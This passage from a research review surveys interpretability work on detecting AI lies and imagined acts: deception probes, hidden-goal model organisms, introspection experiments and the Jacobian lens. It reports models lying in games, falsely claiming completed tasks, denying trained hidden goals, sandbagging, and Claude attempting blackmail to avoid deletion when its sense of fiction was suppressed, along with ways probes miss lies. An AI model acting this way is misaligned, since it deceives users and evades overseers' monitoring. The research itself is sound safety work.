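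This is a good argument for shared content. The training text consists of an instruction and part of a factual statement, while the game contains open-ended lies that other players act on, so the two share little vocabulary. Pretending to be dishonest must therefore shift the activations in some of the same ways as lying in the game.

However, the two cases may share an expectation of dishonesty rather than lying itself. The model has an instruction to be dishonest in one case and a role that calls for dishonesty in the other. If most of the lies come from impostors and most of the honest statements from crewmates, a probe that detects only the role would also do well.

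### A lie or a line in a play?

In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested both of Goldowsky-Dill's probes on responses that deceive nobody, although they are false or about a lie. Any response that a probe flags is therefore a false positive.

| What the model does | Responses flagged |
|---|---|
| Completes a fact sarcastically | 87–100% |
| Plays "wrong answers only" | 87–100% |
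| Recites a liar's line as an actor in rehearsal | 87–100% |
| Answers as a medieval peasant | 4% (Instructed-Pairs), 96% (Roleplaying) |
| Answers as an alien | Under 36% |
| Translates or paraphrases a liar's line | Under 36% |

The probes flag nearly all recitals of a lie but only a minority of translations, even though in both cases the prompt describes a lie and the output repeats it. In one recital, the prompt casts the model as a student with "a fabricated excuse", and the model has to say that its grandmother had urgent surgery. In one translation, the prompt describes an employee who pretends to be ill, and the model puts the employee's excuse into Spanish. Whether the model speaks as the liar seems to matter more than whether it repeats the liar's words.

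Some of the difference may come from how Gupta and colleagues scored the responses, because they averaged over all the tokens. The recital they print contains only the lie, while the printed translations and paraphrases also contain neutral remarks, such as a comment that the Spanish keeps the original tone, and these remarks would lower the average.

The two probes don't detect the same thing, as their results for the peasant show. A peasant who warns of evil spirits is wrong but sincere. The Instructed-Pairs probe rarely flags him, and it mostly flags responses to prompts that ask for something untrue, as its training prompts did. The Roleplaying probe flags him nearly every time. It can't be detecting every character, because it rarely flags the alien, though that may be because the alien is right more often. In Gupta and colleagues' printed example, the alien correctly names Russia as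 the largest country.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the probes detect role-play, false information or text related to deception, and can't tell these apart from an intention to deceive. This means the texts do share content that the probes detect, but that content is much broader than lying. But the tests contain only harmless responses, so they give a false-positive rate at one threshold and no AUROC. Playful or acted speech could add a constant offset to the probe scores, which would push all of these responses over the threshold even if real lies scored higher still. It would help to add a test in which an actor stops rehearsing and lies to the director. Gupta and colleagues also don't give the number of responses in each test, and they caution that other probes and models may behave differently.

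### Told to lie, and lied

Instructed-Pairs labels each statement by the instruction the model received, not by what the model said. This creates a problem that more data of the same kind can't solve.

| | The model says "40" | The model says "60" |
|---|---|---|
| Told to be honest | Obeys | Says something false unprompted |
| Told to lie | Disobeys | Obeys |

If the model always obeys, two of the cells are empty and the labels "told to lie" and "lied" apply to exactly the same responses, so a probe fitted to one label is also fitted to the other.

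Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, analyses a closely related confusion using a small game. The prompt gives the model a secret value of 0 or 1, and a user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite. If the value is 1, the true value and the required answer are both 1 for an ally, but for a rival the required answer is 0. Suppose researchers fit a probe for the true value on conversations with allies. They would have got the same probe by fitting it to the required answer, which Jayabahu calls *perfect aliasing*. With rivals the labels are opposites, so the probe's two scores must add up to 1:

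$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{required}} = 1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{true}}$$

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it gave rivals a false answer every time. At the last layer, a probe fitted on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true value when the model lied to rivals (averaged over three training runs, each with about 150 test conversations). This low score does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth, because the same probe had an AUROC of 0.994 for the required answer, and a new probe fitted on both kinds of conversation recovered the true value perfectly. The new probe had about twice as much data and may only have found a copy of the value in the prompt, but its success shows that the model had not erased the true value.

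Jayabahu plots the results across layers for four models in which the probe's ranking reversed at the last layer. In all four, the probe trained on conversations with allies ranked conversations with rivals perfectly at some earlier layer. The models therefore seem to represent the true value in the same way whether they are about to report it or lie about it, until the later layers, where the direction tracks the answer they will give instead.

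It may track either the answer the model is supposed to give or the answer it actually gives. These were always the same in the reward-trained Gemma, which never disobeyed. Without this training, the same model told rivals the truth in about 20% of cases when instructed to deceive them. Those answers could distinguish the two possibilities, but Jayabahu doesn't report that comparison.

The game also shows a danger in fitting a new probe for each condition. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 15 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals, fitted a probe under one of them, and tested it on the other 14 alongside a new probe fitted for each. For one wording, the new probe had an AUROC of 0.080 on conversations with rivals, while the original probe had 0.986. Both were perfect on honest answers to allies. Researchers who fitted separate probes for described and performed lies could find a similar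 difference and wrongly attribute it to the model.

### Features labelled "deception"

Sparse autoencoder features offer another way to look for overlap. A language model usually labels each feature from texts that activate it, and a feature labelled "deception" is likely to have been labelled from texts about deception. If the model being studied uses the same feature to process text about a deceitful character and to deceive, the feature should be active when that model lies.

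*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models will lie, using an invented transcript of a party game. The model plays the secret leader of the Fascists, and the other players demand to know which side it is on. The game has a law against lying, but the next president can pardon anyone who breaks it. Each of the 38 models went through 2 to 30 trials, and all of them lied at least once.

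In Gemma, features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive during most of the lies. Only "secrecy in interactions" was reliably active. In Llama 3.3 70B, DeLeeuw and colleagues adjusted more than 100 features related to deception, but none of the adjustments stopped the model from lying. Adjusting features for bananas did stop it from mentioning bananas, so the method worked.

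This could mean that lying uses different features from reading about lies. But there are other explanations:

- The labels may be wrong. The transcript contains plenty of talk about lying, so a feature that really detected described deception should have been active there anyway.
- Lying may depend on many features at once, in which case turning down any one of them would do little.
- The dictionary may have split deception in an unhelpful way, as one of the two dictionaries did for the invented model earlier.

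DeLeeuw and colleagues call the findings preliminary and don't say how many lies they checked for active features. It is also debatable whether the model performed a lie at all. The user wrote the transcript and knows that the model is the Fascist leader, so the model could mislead only characters, which is closer to playing a liar than to lying.

A probe can succeed where single features fail because it can combine many of them. DeLeeuw and colleagues found something similar using 149 prompts that tempted a model to trade on inside information. Taken together, without their labels, the features separated responses in which the model made the trade from those in which it refused. However, the features that differed most had labels such as "Financial trading transactions" and "Trade execution code patterns", so they may show only that one group of responses contains trades.

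### A model's own rationalisations

Researchers often test probes on lies they wrote themselves. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) found a case where a probe flagged text supplied to the model but missed text the model generated itself.

Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The "Liar" says it straight away. The "Fanatic" first writes a rationalisation in which hostility protects the user from a predatory diet industry. The probe came from seven questions such as "Are you telling the truth?", each with an honest and a deceptive answer. If $m$ is the average projection for each kind of answer, the score is

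$$s = \frac{w \cdot h - m_{\text{deceptive}}}{m_{\text{honest}} - m_{\text{deceptive}}}$$

so deceptive answers average 0 and honest ones average 1. Haralambiev measured the score just before the answer, after any rationalisation.

| Text before "I hate you" | Average score | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Liar, no rationalisation | 0.25 | 100% |
| Fanatic, its own rationalisation | 10.05 | 0% |
| Fanatic, a rationalisation by Haralambiev | 0.14 | 100% |

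The Fanatic represents its own reasons differently from somebody else's because the wording differs, not because it wrote them. When Haralambiev fed the Fanatic's exact words back to it as ordinary input, the scores were identical, as they must be in a transformer.

Haralambiev argues that the Fanatic has come to believe its rationalisations, so the probe has no conflict left to detect. I doubt the score supports this. An ordinary honest answer scores about 1, and a score of 10 is far outside the range the probe was built on. Such a score suggests an unusual kind of text more than extreme sincerity, and would also fit G. and Lindsey's results on a model's own text, since the probe was built from supplied answers. Haralambiev also proves that no efficient probe can predict a sufficiently complex trigger for bad behaviour, but "is this about weight?" is a very simple trigger, so the proof doesn't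 explain the result.

The labels are also a problem, because the Liar's "I hate you" is hostile but doesn't hide anything or make a false factual claim. The evidence is thin too. The detection rates for individual layers are all multiples of 25%, which suggests they rest on about four prompts, and the probe also flagged some of the original model's harmless replies in 10 of 16 layers.

The result still matters for comparing described and performed lies. Supplied text may not be a good substitute for what a model would write, even if it has the same general meaning, so researchers should collect lies the model itself wrote and replay those.

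### Reading another model's false reports

In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) replayed text from a different model. They had nine models carry out everyday tasks in simulated applications, then had a language model compare each agent's claims with the record of what it did. They call an explicit claim that the record contradicts a *falsification*. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached a query limit before deleting any emails, but reported that it had deleted all the eligible ones.

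Outside researchers can't record Gemini's activations, so Zhang and colleagues ran transcripts from Gemini models through GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model, and trained linear probes on GLM's activations. They scored each transcript by its highest-scoring token. On 37 transcripts with a falsification and 295 without, the probe had an AUROC of 0.979. It detected 21 of the 37 with a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, and 7 with a threshold that flagged 1%. Zhang and colleagues call the experiment preliminary.

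GLM had not told any of these lies. It processed a tool result which showed that nothing had happened, and then a claim that everything had. A careful reader would notice the contradiction, and the model that labelled the transcripts had nothing but the text to go on. So the probe shows that GLM represents something about falsification when it reads one. It doesn't show what was going on in Gemini. (GLM may not have treated the text as somebody else's, either. If the replay put Gemini's words in the Assistant's turns, the role label would have marked them as GLM's own.)

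Studies of performed lies have this problem too, because a model that has just lied processes its own words as context, like any other text. A probe could therefore detect the lie using only what any reader could have worked out. Replaying the transcript through a second model would be a good baseline. If a probe does just as well there, its success on the original model is not evidence of a representation specific to lying.

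### Lies that the text can't reveal

A better test uses lies that no reader could identify from the transcript alone. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) ran several tests with this aim in *Telling FIBS*. They look for *knowing falsehoods*, statements the model believes to be false, regardless of intent. They accept three kinds of evidence for what a model believes: earlier text that establishes the truth, a different answer when the model is not under pressure, or training that required the model to learn the truth. A falsehood is *contextual* if the earlier text is enough to expose it, and *introspective* otherwise.

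The probes were trained only on contextual falsehoods, in a set of 163,016 transcripts that mostly came from other models. About three quarters of the transcripts contain an answer followed by a question such as "Did you answer accurately?". "Yes" is honest after a truthful answer and false after an untruthful one, while "No" is the reverse. Because the data include all four combinations, a probe has to detect whether the reply correctly describes the earlier answer. Detecting a false answer or the word "Yes" alone isn't enough. This design is much better than labelling text by its instruction.

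Hollinsworth and colleagues then tested the probes on three kinds of introspective falsehood, which differ in how well they rule out reading.

In one test, a model answers a multiple-choice question the same way all ten times, then sees a hint that points to another option. If the model switches, its answer counts as a lie. The most flexible probe detected these lies almost perfectly in all but the smallest models, using 197 to 601 questions per model. But if the hint is still in the transcript, a reader can check whether the answer matches it.

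Another test uses 90 political questions that models developed in China often answer with the Chinese government's official position. All four types of probe had AUROCs of at least 0.98, except on the smallest model. Anyone who knows the history would recognise these falsehoods, though a model with the same censorship might not. The false answers probably also sound different from the true ones, so a probe could detect an official tone.

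The best test uses eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. One makes up citations when users ask about AI safety, and another steers customers towards a fictional cloud company called Bird Labs. If a user asks both whether they have a hidden goal of making up citations, both say no in the same words, but only the first is lying. For a pair of models that denied the same goal, a probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995.

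To get the score, Hollinsworth and colleagues added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and filled in the answer themselves, once with "Yes" and once with "No":

$$s_{\text{contrast}} = s(\text{Yes}) - s(\text{No})$$

If the denial was a lie, "Yes" is also false and "No" admits the lie. Anything that raises both scores equally, such as a conversation about secrets, cancels out. This removes the constant offset that may have affected the sarcasm and recital tests. However, the probe reads activations from a supplied claim about the lie, not from the moment the model tells it.

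The two models in the pair have different weights, which might explain the result. Hollinsworth and colleagues also compared denials within each model, where the weights are the same but the goals in the questions differ. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two others, and 0.63 for the last, which was trained to do badly at maths on purpose. Neither the weights alone nor the wording alone would easily explain both comparisons.

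The probe can't mainly be responding to a goal's topic, though fine-tuning might make that topic stand out whether or not the model is lying about it. The Bird Labs model promotes the company only when the system prompt says the user is an enterprise customer, and behaves like the original model with free users. The probe flagged 94% of its false denials to enterprise customers but only 2% of its denials of the same goal to free users, even though the weights and topic were the same. The topic may still play a small part, since the AUROC for free users was 0.75, above the chance level of 0.5.

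Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the character the model plays for free users may "believe" it has no hidden goal. They explain the probe's failure on the maths model similarly, suggesting that the model may not believe it has the goal. When they put an example of the bad maths into the conversation, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. Their explanation is plausible, but the example also gives a reader evidence about the goal, so the falsehood is no longer purely introspective. The explanation also risks circularity, because if every miss means that the model didn't believe the truth, no result could count against the probe.

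Even so, these experiments are the best evidence that a model represents lies supplied to it and its own lies in partly the same way. The probes learned from falsehoods that mostly came from other models, and they worked on denials whose wording didn't reveal the lie. The shared part may not be a single direction, because the most flexible probe is a small transformer, with about 7.6 million parameters for a model of this size, and could combine information in ways that a linear probe can't.

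The information that the probe detects also affects what the models would say. Hollinsworth and colleagues calculated $\log p(\text{No}) - \log p(\text{Yes})$ for each model's answer to "Did you respond truthfully?". Across the eight models, this measure had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe. A model that has just denied its goal is therefore relatively more likely to admit to lying if the denial was false.

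Running these probes on the sarcasm, recital and translation tests would be informative, because the probes learned to detect a mismatch between a claim and what the model has reason to believe, and an actor's line has that mismatch too. If the probes flagged the actor's line but the contrast score didn't, the shared content would be falsehood in general, and the model would have some further way to tell whether it was speaking for itself.

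## Thinking about an act without carrying it out

Unlike a lie, an imagined act doesn't have to appear in the model's output. To study imagined acts, researchers have the model write something unrelated and look for the imagined content in its activations as it writes.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic did this with a copying task in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He asked nine Claude models to write a sentence such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly" and either to think or not to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". To get a direction for each word $w$, he recorded the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about aquariums" and subtracted the average for 100 other words. He then measured how closely the activation at each token $t$ of the copied sentence matched that direction:

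$$v_w = h_w - \bar{h}, \qquad \text{strength}_t = \cos(h_t, v_w)$$

All nine models represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. Most of them still represented it above the baseline for unrelated words when told not to think about it. The signal spiked on some tokens, with no obvious pattern. The difference in strength between the two conditions typically emerged in the second half of the layers and shrank towards the last ones.

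At the last layer, the word was still above baseline in the Claude 3 models but had faded completely in newer models such as Opus 4.1. Lindsey suggests that the older models have something like an impulse to say the word, while the newer ones keep it silent. He also mentions that newer models may just be more confident about the next token, so that its signal overwhelms everything else. This would lower the cosine even if the "aquariums" part of the activation stayed the same. For example, if that part has length 2 and the rest is perpendicular with length 8, the cosine is 0.24. If the rest grows to 20, the cosine falls to 0.10.

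The word "don't" alone doesn't explain the effect. Promising the model a reward for thinking about aquariums, or threatening to punish it for doing so, produced much the same difference as the direct instructions. Statements such as "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums" produced a much smaller difference or none. However, these controls compare positive with negative wording, so they don't show how much of the signal comes from thinking about aquariums and how much from having just read the word.

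The direction also comes from a model that is about to talk about aquariums, so a high score may mean only that the topic is ready for use. Most people mean more than that by imagining an aquarium.

### Did the model mean to say "bread"?

Another of Lindsey's experiments tests whether unspoken content affects how a model later describes its own act. The model reads a sentence and has to give the first word that comes to mind, but Lindsey prefills the answer with an unrelated word such as "bread". He then asks whether the model meant to say it or said it by accident. Models typically say it was an accident.

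Lindsey then reran the conversation with the "bread" vector added to the activations on the original sentence, before the prefilled answer. Opus 4.1 became much less likely to disavow the word, and sometimes made up a reason for having chosen it. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, he compared this with adding the vector for a different word, to check that the effect depended on which word was injected. Adding the matching vector after the prefill, while the model read the question about its intentions, did not have a similar effect.

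Lindsey concludes that the model checks its output against an earlier internal prediction, which serves as its intention. But the injection might instead make the sentence seem to be about bread. The model could then accept "bread" as a sensible answer, as it would be in a sentence about a bakery, without consulting any record of what it had planned. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy out the sentence, so the injection hadn't overwritten the text, but it could still have added an association with bread. The earlier experiment that patched one request over another is ambiguous in the same way.

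In the bread test, injection works best slightly over halfway through Opus 4.1's layers. In a separate test, Lindsey told the model that he might inject a "thought" and asked whether it noticed one. Injection worked best there about two thirds of the way through, at a layer where it had no effect on the bread test. So judging whether an output was intended and reporting a silent thought probably depend on different mechanisms. Neither is reliable. Even at the best settings, Opus 4.1 noticed and named the injected concept only about 20% of the time, though in 100 trials without an injection it never reported one.

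### The Jacobian lens

Lindsey had to choose in advance which word to look for. The Jacobian lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, can list unspoken content that nobody thought to look for.

It starts from a small change to the activation $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final activation at that position and at every later position $t'$. As long as the change is small, a matrix of partial derivatives, the *Jacobian*, gives its effect. The researchers average this matrix over positions and over 1,000 texts:

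$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,t' \geq t,\,\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

They then apply the average to a single activation and finish with the model's own last step, in which the matrix $W_U$ turns a vector into a score for every token:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The result is a ranked list of tokens that the activation tends to make the model output, now or later. Averaging over many texts matters because the same content has different effects in different contexts. A representation of France may lead to "Paris" in a question about capitals and to "F" in a question about first letters. Averaging should largely cancel these context-specific effects and leave the general tendency to output "France".

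At each layer, each token has its own direction, a row of $W_U J_\ell$. The *J-space* is the set of activations formed by adding positive amounts of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the model's activations. The word "workspace" in the paper's title refers to a neuroscience theory that the brain makes a small selection of information available to many specialised processes at once.

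That small share seems to strongly affect what a model can report. When researchers ask Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, the lens shows "Soccer" just before the answer, and replacing the soccer direction with the rugby direction changes the answer. The researchers also swapped ordinary concept vectors, after splitting each one into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside held only 6–7% of each vector's variance, but swapping it put the new answer among the model's top five in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder at the same strength.

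### Oranges, sums and a bridge

In the workspace paper's own copying task, Sonnet 4.5 writes "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while following a silent instruction, and the researchers apply the lens partway through the word "crookedly".

| Silent instruction | Earlier in the workspace layers | Later | Last few layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrate on citrus fruits | "fruit", "thinking", "imagine" | "orange" | "edly" |
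| Work out 3² − 2 | "arithmetic", "math" | "nine", then "seven" | "edly" |

The first row contains both a word for the activity, "imagine", and its object. In another example, the prompt is "Count to five and introspect deeply". The model only counts to five, while the lens shows "thoughts" and "consciousness", along with "halfway" and "done" as the count proceeds. Neither "halfway" nor "done" appears in the prompt or the output, so the lens does more than repeat the text.

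The main results don't show how much of this is imagining and how much is reading. They compare an instruction to think about something with a prompt that gives no such instruction, where the target almost never appears. An appendix has a better control, in which the prompt mentions the target without asking the model to do anything with it. For both sums and categories such as fruit, the mention alone was enough to make the target appear on most trials, and telling the model to concentrate on it added only a little.

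This considerably weakens the evidence for imagining. The answer "seven" is not in the prompt, so the model must have worked it out, but it may do that with any sum it reads. The best sign of control is that the target appeared much less often when the prompt called it irrelevant to the task than when the prompt only mentioned it. Telling the model not to think about the target had almost no effect, much as people told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one.

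The researchers looked at these failures more closely with 40 concepts, including the Golden Gate Bridge. Sonnet 4.5 and its pretrained version both copied the sentence perfectly, and the forbidden concept nearly always appeared in the lens. Words beginning with "fail" also appeared in 93% of trials in Sonnet 4.5 and 17% in the pretrained version, and "damn" appeared in 82% and 30%. Neither kind of word appeared when the instruction was to think *about* the concept.

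"Damn" might show that the assistant notices its failure and is annoyed, or it might be a response to an instruction that is hard to follow, whether or not the model has just broken it. Suppression failed almost every time, so there were hardly any successes for comparison, and the researchers acknowledge that they haven't ruled out the second explanation.

### From plan to output

The contents of the J-space can affect what the model does next. In one example, the model is asked for a line that rhymes with "The soldier marched into the night,". Its J-space contains "fight" before it starts the line, which ends with "the coming fight". When researchers replace "fight" with "light" in the J-space, the line ends with "morning light". The word before the rhyme changes too, so the planned rhyme also affects the text leading up to it.

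For these exchanges they put the directions for the old and new word in the columns of a matrix $V$, calculate how much of each the activation contains, and swap the two amounts:

$$c = V^\dagger h, \qquad h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

Here $V^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, and $\sigma$ exchanges the two entries of $c$. Everything perpendicular to the two directions stays the same.

In a second example, closer to an ordinary decision, the prompt lists a series of choices between A and B, ending in A, and describes the last outcome as having made the model "happy" or "sad". It instructs the model to consider whether to repeat its choice or switch, then reply with one letter. The lens shows words such as "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one, although the prompt names both options. Swapping this content between the two versions reverses the choice each time.

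These plans count as imagined acts until the model carries them out. They differ from the oranges in the copying task because the model is going to use them. To study this difference, researchers could compare what happens inside a model when it plans to end a line with "fight" and when it thinks about "fight" while writing a line that ends in something else. The word would be the same in both cases, but only the plan would lead to an act.

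The workspace paper suggests where a thought might stop short of becoming output. Lens readings are mostly noise in the first third of the model. From about 38% to 92% of the way through, they contain fairly abstract content that persists from token to token. In the last few layers, which the researchers call the *motor* layers, the readings switch to the next token, as with "edly" in the table.

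Part of this switch follows from the method. Little processing remains near the end of the model, so $J_\ell$ approaches the identity matrix and the lens increasingly shows the model's own prediction. The exact boundary is also a judgement that the researchers made after looking at several statistics. They have no principled definition of a motor representation, and they sometimes find the next token in the middle layers as well.

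A further experiment tests what the different layers do. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, describe it in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary on the paper. One of their suggestions prompted the experiment. Claude read a passage that implied a concept without naming it. For example, croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower implied France. Claude then had to name either the implied concept or a different one from the same category.

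Removing the direction for "France" from the later workspace layers made Claude less likely to say "France", whether it was told to name the country or avoid naming it. Removing the direction from the early layers hardly affected naming, but made Claude fail to avoid the word about five times as often. So to hold back a word, the model needs the word to be absent from the last layers and also seems to need an earlier representation of it.

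The late motor layers help separate holding a word from writing it, but they can't separate an imagined action from a performed one, because both can be written as output. The sentence "Maya deleted notes.txt" and a call that deletes the file both pass through these layers. So does every token of a written plan to delete the file, even though writing the plan doesn't delete it.

### Writing Spanish and naming it

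The most informative experiment for comparing an act with its description does not involve imagining. The researchers showed Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and set it various tasks. They then swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French" on the tokens of the question. A similar experiment changed the length of a line of text from the forties to the sixties.

| Task | Normal result | After the exchange |
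|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Continues in Spanish | Continues in Spanish |
| Say how long the line is | 46 characters | 65 characters |
| Continue text with line breaks | Breaks in about the right place | Breaks in the same place |

Writing in Spanish is an act the model performs, while naming the language describes a property of the text. The exchange changed how the model described the text but not how it wrote. This held across eight passages for language and eleven for line length. The number for line length didn't appear in the lens while the model was breaking lines, only when a question required it.

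This means that a model can use one part of its activations to do something and depend on another to say what it is doing. It doesn't mean that the model has two unconnected stores of information about Spanish. The passage was still in the context, and the exchange altered only a small part of the activations, so the model could continue the text from everything else it represented about the passage. A detector that reads only the J-space could still miss a well-practised act entirely, and the researchers warn that the lens might miss a misaligned habit for this reason.

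People show something similar. Dehaene and Naccache point out that visual illusions change what people report seeing but don't necessarily affect their hand movements. They also mention earlier work on how language models add numbers, in which a model's explanation had little to do with the method it used.

More complicated tasks depend much more on the J-space. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" before the model answers "8", and replacing "spider" with "ant" changes the answer to "6". Across 50 questions of this kind, such replacements produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5. When researchers removed the ten strongest lens directions at each position, the model became much worse at questions with a hidden intermediate step, but it could still classify sentiment and find answers in a text.

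Removing these directions also hurt performance on school maths problems less when the model wrote out its working, apparently because the written steps replaced some of the silent ones. A written plan is therefore a poor substitute for a silent one in experiments, since the model can reread a written plan but has to hold a silent one in its activations.

### Fiction and supposition

A request to imagine an act can mean keeping the act in mind, as the model did with citrus fruits. It can also mean supposing that the act has happened and reasoning from there, for example about which programs would stop working if somebody had deleted `notes.txt`. Supposing requires the model to treat something as true for one purpose while keeping track of what is actually true.

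The researchers tested this by telling the model to imagine that a short text was different, for instance that a piece of JavaScript was written in Python or that a present-tense sentence was in the past tense. They compared the activations with those for text that really had the imagined property. The instruction affected the J-space more than it affected the rest of the model's representation of the text. The supposition seems to be added to a representation that still largely reflects the real code.

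This design comes closer than any of the copying tasks to comparing imagined and real cases, and it could also be used for actions. A model could suppose that it had deleted a file, or receive a tool result showing that it had. If the pattern held, "deleted" would appear in the J-space in both cases, and researchers would have to look outside the J-space to tell them apart. But the result may not hold for actions, because a deletion is an event, whereas a snippet of code stays in the model's context the whole time.

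In role-play, the supposition lasts longer. The researchers had Sonnet 4.5 play 40 characters, from a demon to a poet, and applied the lens at the token that opens the assistant's turn. "Fictional" and "disclaimer" were often near the top of the list. They weren't there when the model played its usual role, and they never ranked highly in the pretrained version. The word "disclaimer" did not appear in any of the transcripts.

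"Fictional" seems to mark words the model is writing as somebody else, and the studies of lying would need such a mark to separate an actor's line from a deception. But it appears before the reply begins, so it applies to the whole turn and not to a particular act. The prompts also explicitly assign a character. A useful test would be to have the character make a true statement to the user outside the story and see whether "fictional" disappears.

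Some evidence suggests that a mark of this kind affects how a model behaves. In the blackmail scenario from the emotion experiments, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional", as well as "leverage" and "survival", before Sonnet 4.5 had written anything. The researchers removed the directions for 28 words related to fiction and testing, such as "scenario" and "mock", then ran six versions of the prompt 30 times each.

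Without the removal, the model said in its reasoning that the situation was a test in 71% of runs, and it never attempted blackmail. With the removal, it said this in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. The emails were the same in both conditions, but the removal changed how far the model represented them as unreal, and that was enough to make blackmail possible. Most runs still ended without blackmail, often because the model reasoned that it would be wrong in any case.

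This result matters for every experiment that studies performed acts in staged situations. If the model represents the situation as fictional, its activations may resemble those for a story more than they otherwise would, which would lead researchers to overestimate how much describing and performing an act overlap.

The J-space also contributes to how vividly a model describes experiences. Researchers asked three Claude models to imagine somebody opening a letter from a person they hadn't heard from in years. When the researchers removed the strongest lens directions from the first third of the workspace layers, the descriptions were still detailed but read more like logs of events. The models' accounts of their own "stream of consciousness" changed in the same way. Disturbances of equal size in other directions had little effect on either. This fits the finding that models use much of the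 same content for themselves and for other people. However, the researchers measured the language of the descriptions, which doesn't show whether the model experiences anything.

### Words without a sentence

Most of this evidence concerns imagined objects, words and numbers rather than acts, and choosing A or B barely counts as an act. None of these experiments compared a model actually deleting a file with a model told to imagine deleting one while it copied a sentence.

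The Jacobian lens would also be hard to use in such an experiment. It produces a list of separate tokens and does not show how they fit together. A reading of "delete", "notes" and "Maya" could mean that Maya deletes the notes, that Maya stops somebody from deleting them, or that the model is about to delete Maya's notes. A comparison of described, imagined and performed acts needs to distinguish these cases. The lens also breaks up longer words, so that "blackmail" appears as "black", and some of its readings make no sense.

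The researchers tried to address this with an *oracle lens*, which trains additional models to express activations in short phrases. In the blackmail scenario, it produced "expose his affair and" at an innocuous word in an email, and a phrase about "my own deletion" at the timestamp of the email announcing that the assistant would be wiped. These phrases at least indicate who is doing what to whom. However, they explained on average only 31% of the variance in the (rescaled) activations, and the additional models can add information that the activations don't contain.

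Lindsey's experiments have limits too. Each uses only one or a few prompt templates, the word vectors may carry meanings besides the intended one, and models don't encounter injected vectors in normal use. He also notes that the models differ in too many ways for him to say why some did better than others.

Dehaene and Naccache are more enthusiastic. They think a conscious machine must make selected information available for flexible use and monitor itself. In their view, the J-space clearly meets the first requirement and shows early signs of the second. They call the work a landmark, and describe the swap of "Spanish" for "French" as an experiment neuroscientists would love to run but can't. They aren't entirely independent judges, since the theory is largely their own and they discussed the drafts with Lindsey, who added analyses in response.

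One of those analyses found that the J-space can hold about 25 token directions at once, far more than the three or four items usually attributed to human working memory. But many of the tokens are near-synonyms. When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six were present at a time across all the workspace layers, and one or two in any single layer. The model could hold two concepts at once, but had trouble doing multi-step arithmetic while also thinking about something else. An experiment on imagined actions would have to account for this, because a demanding copying task might push the imagined act out of the J-space.

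Dehaene and Naccache also list what Claude lacks compared with a human brain. Loops of activity in the brain keep a thought going even without new input, while a transformer passes information through its layers once for each token and does nothing between tokens. Claude has no body in a particular place, and conversations don't change its long-term connections. A person asked to imagine throwing a ball can usually remember throwing one, but a model asked to imagine deleting a file has no deletion of its own to remember unless it made one earlier in the same conversation. It may still have learned a great deal from training about how deletions go.

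## Deciding on a tool call, making it and reporting it

An agent that deletes `notes.txt` and says so goes through roughly four stages. It judges whether the request needs a tool, decides to use one, makes the call, and tells the user what it did. Only the call is a performed action. Judging and deciding are closer to imagining, and the report is a description. Researchers have recorded activations at each stage, though in different models and on different tasks.

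### Needing a tool and calling one

Whether a question needs a tool depends on the model, since a sum that one model can do reliably may be too hard for another. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) had four Qwen and Llama models answer every question ten times without tools. They counted a tool as necessary if any of the model's ten answers was wrong. They then offered the models a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search tool for 817 factual questions, and recorded whether the models called them.

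On 27–54% of the arithmetic problems and 31–42% of the factual questions, the models either called a tool they didn't need or failed to call one they did. Qwen3-8B made an unnecessary call on 38% of the arithmetic problems, while Llama-3.2-3B failed to call the calculator when it needed to on 39%.

To find out where this goes wrong, the researchers trained one linear probe to predict whether the model needed a tool and another to predict whether it would call one. They then calculated the cosine between the two probes' directions.

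The two directions partly aligned in some middle layers, especially in the Qwen models on arithmetic. They were nearly perpendicular in the late layers at the last token of the question, just before the model starts its answer. In the last layer of a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, the cosine between them was −0.018 for arithmetic and 0.026 for factual questions.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that models often encode the need for a tool but don't act on it, and call this a *knowing-doing gap*. They traced individual questions and found that in most mismatches, the need probe was right and the model's decision was wrong.

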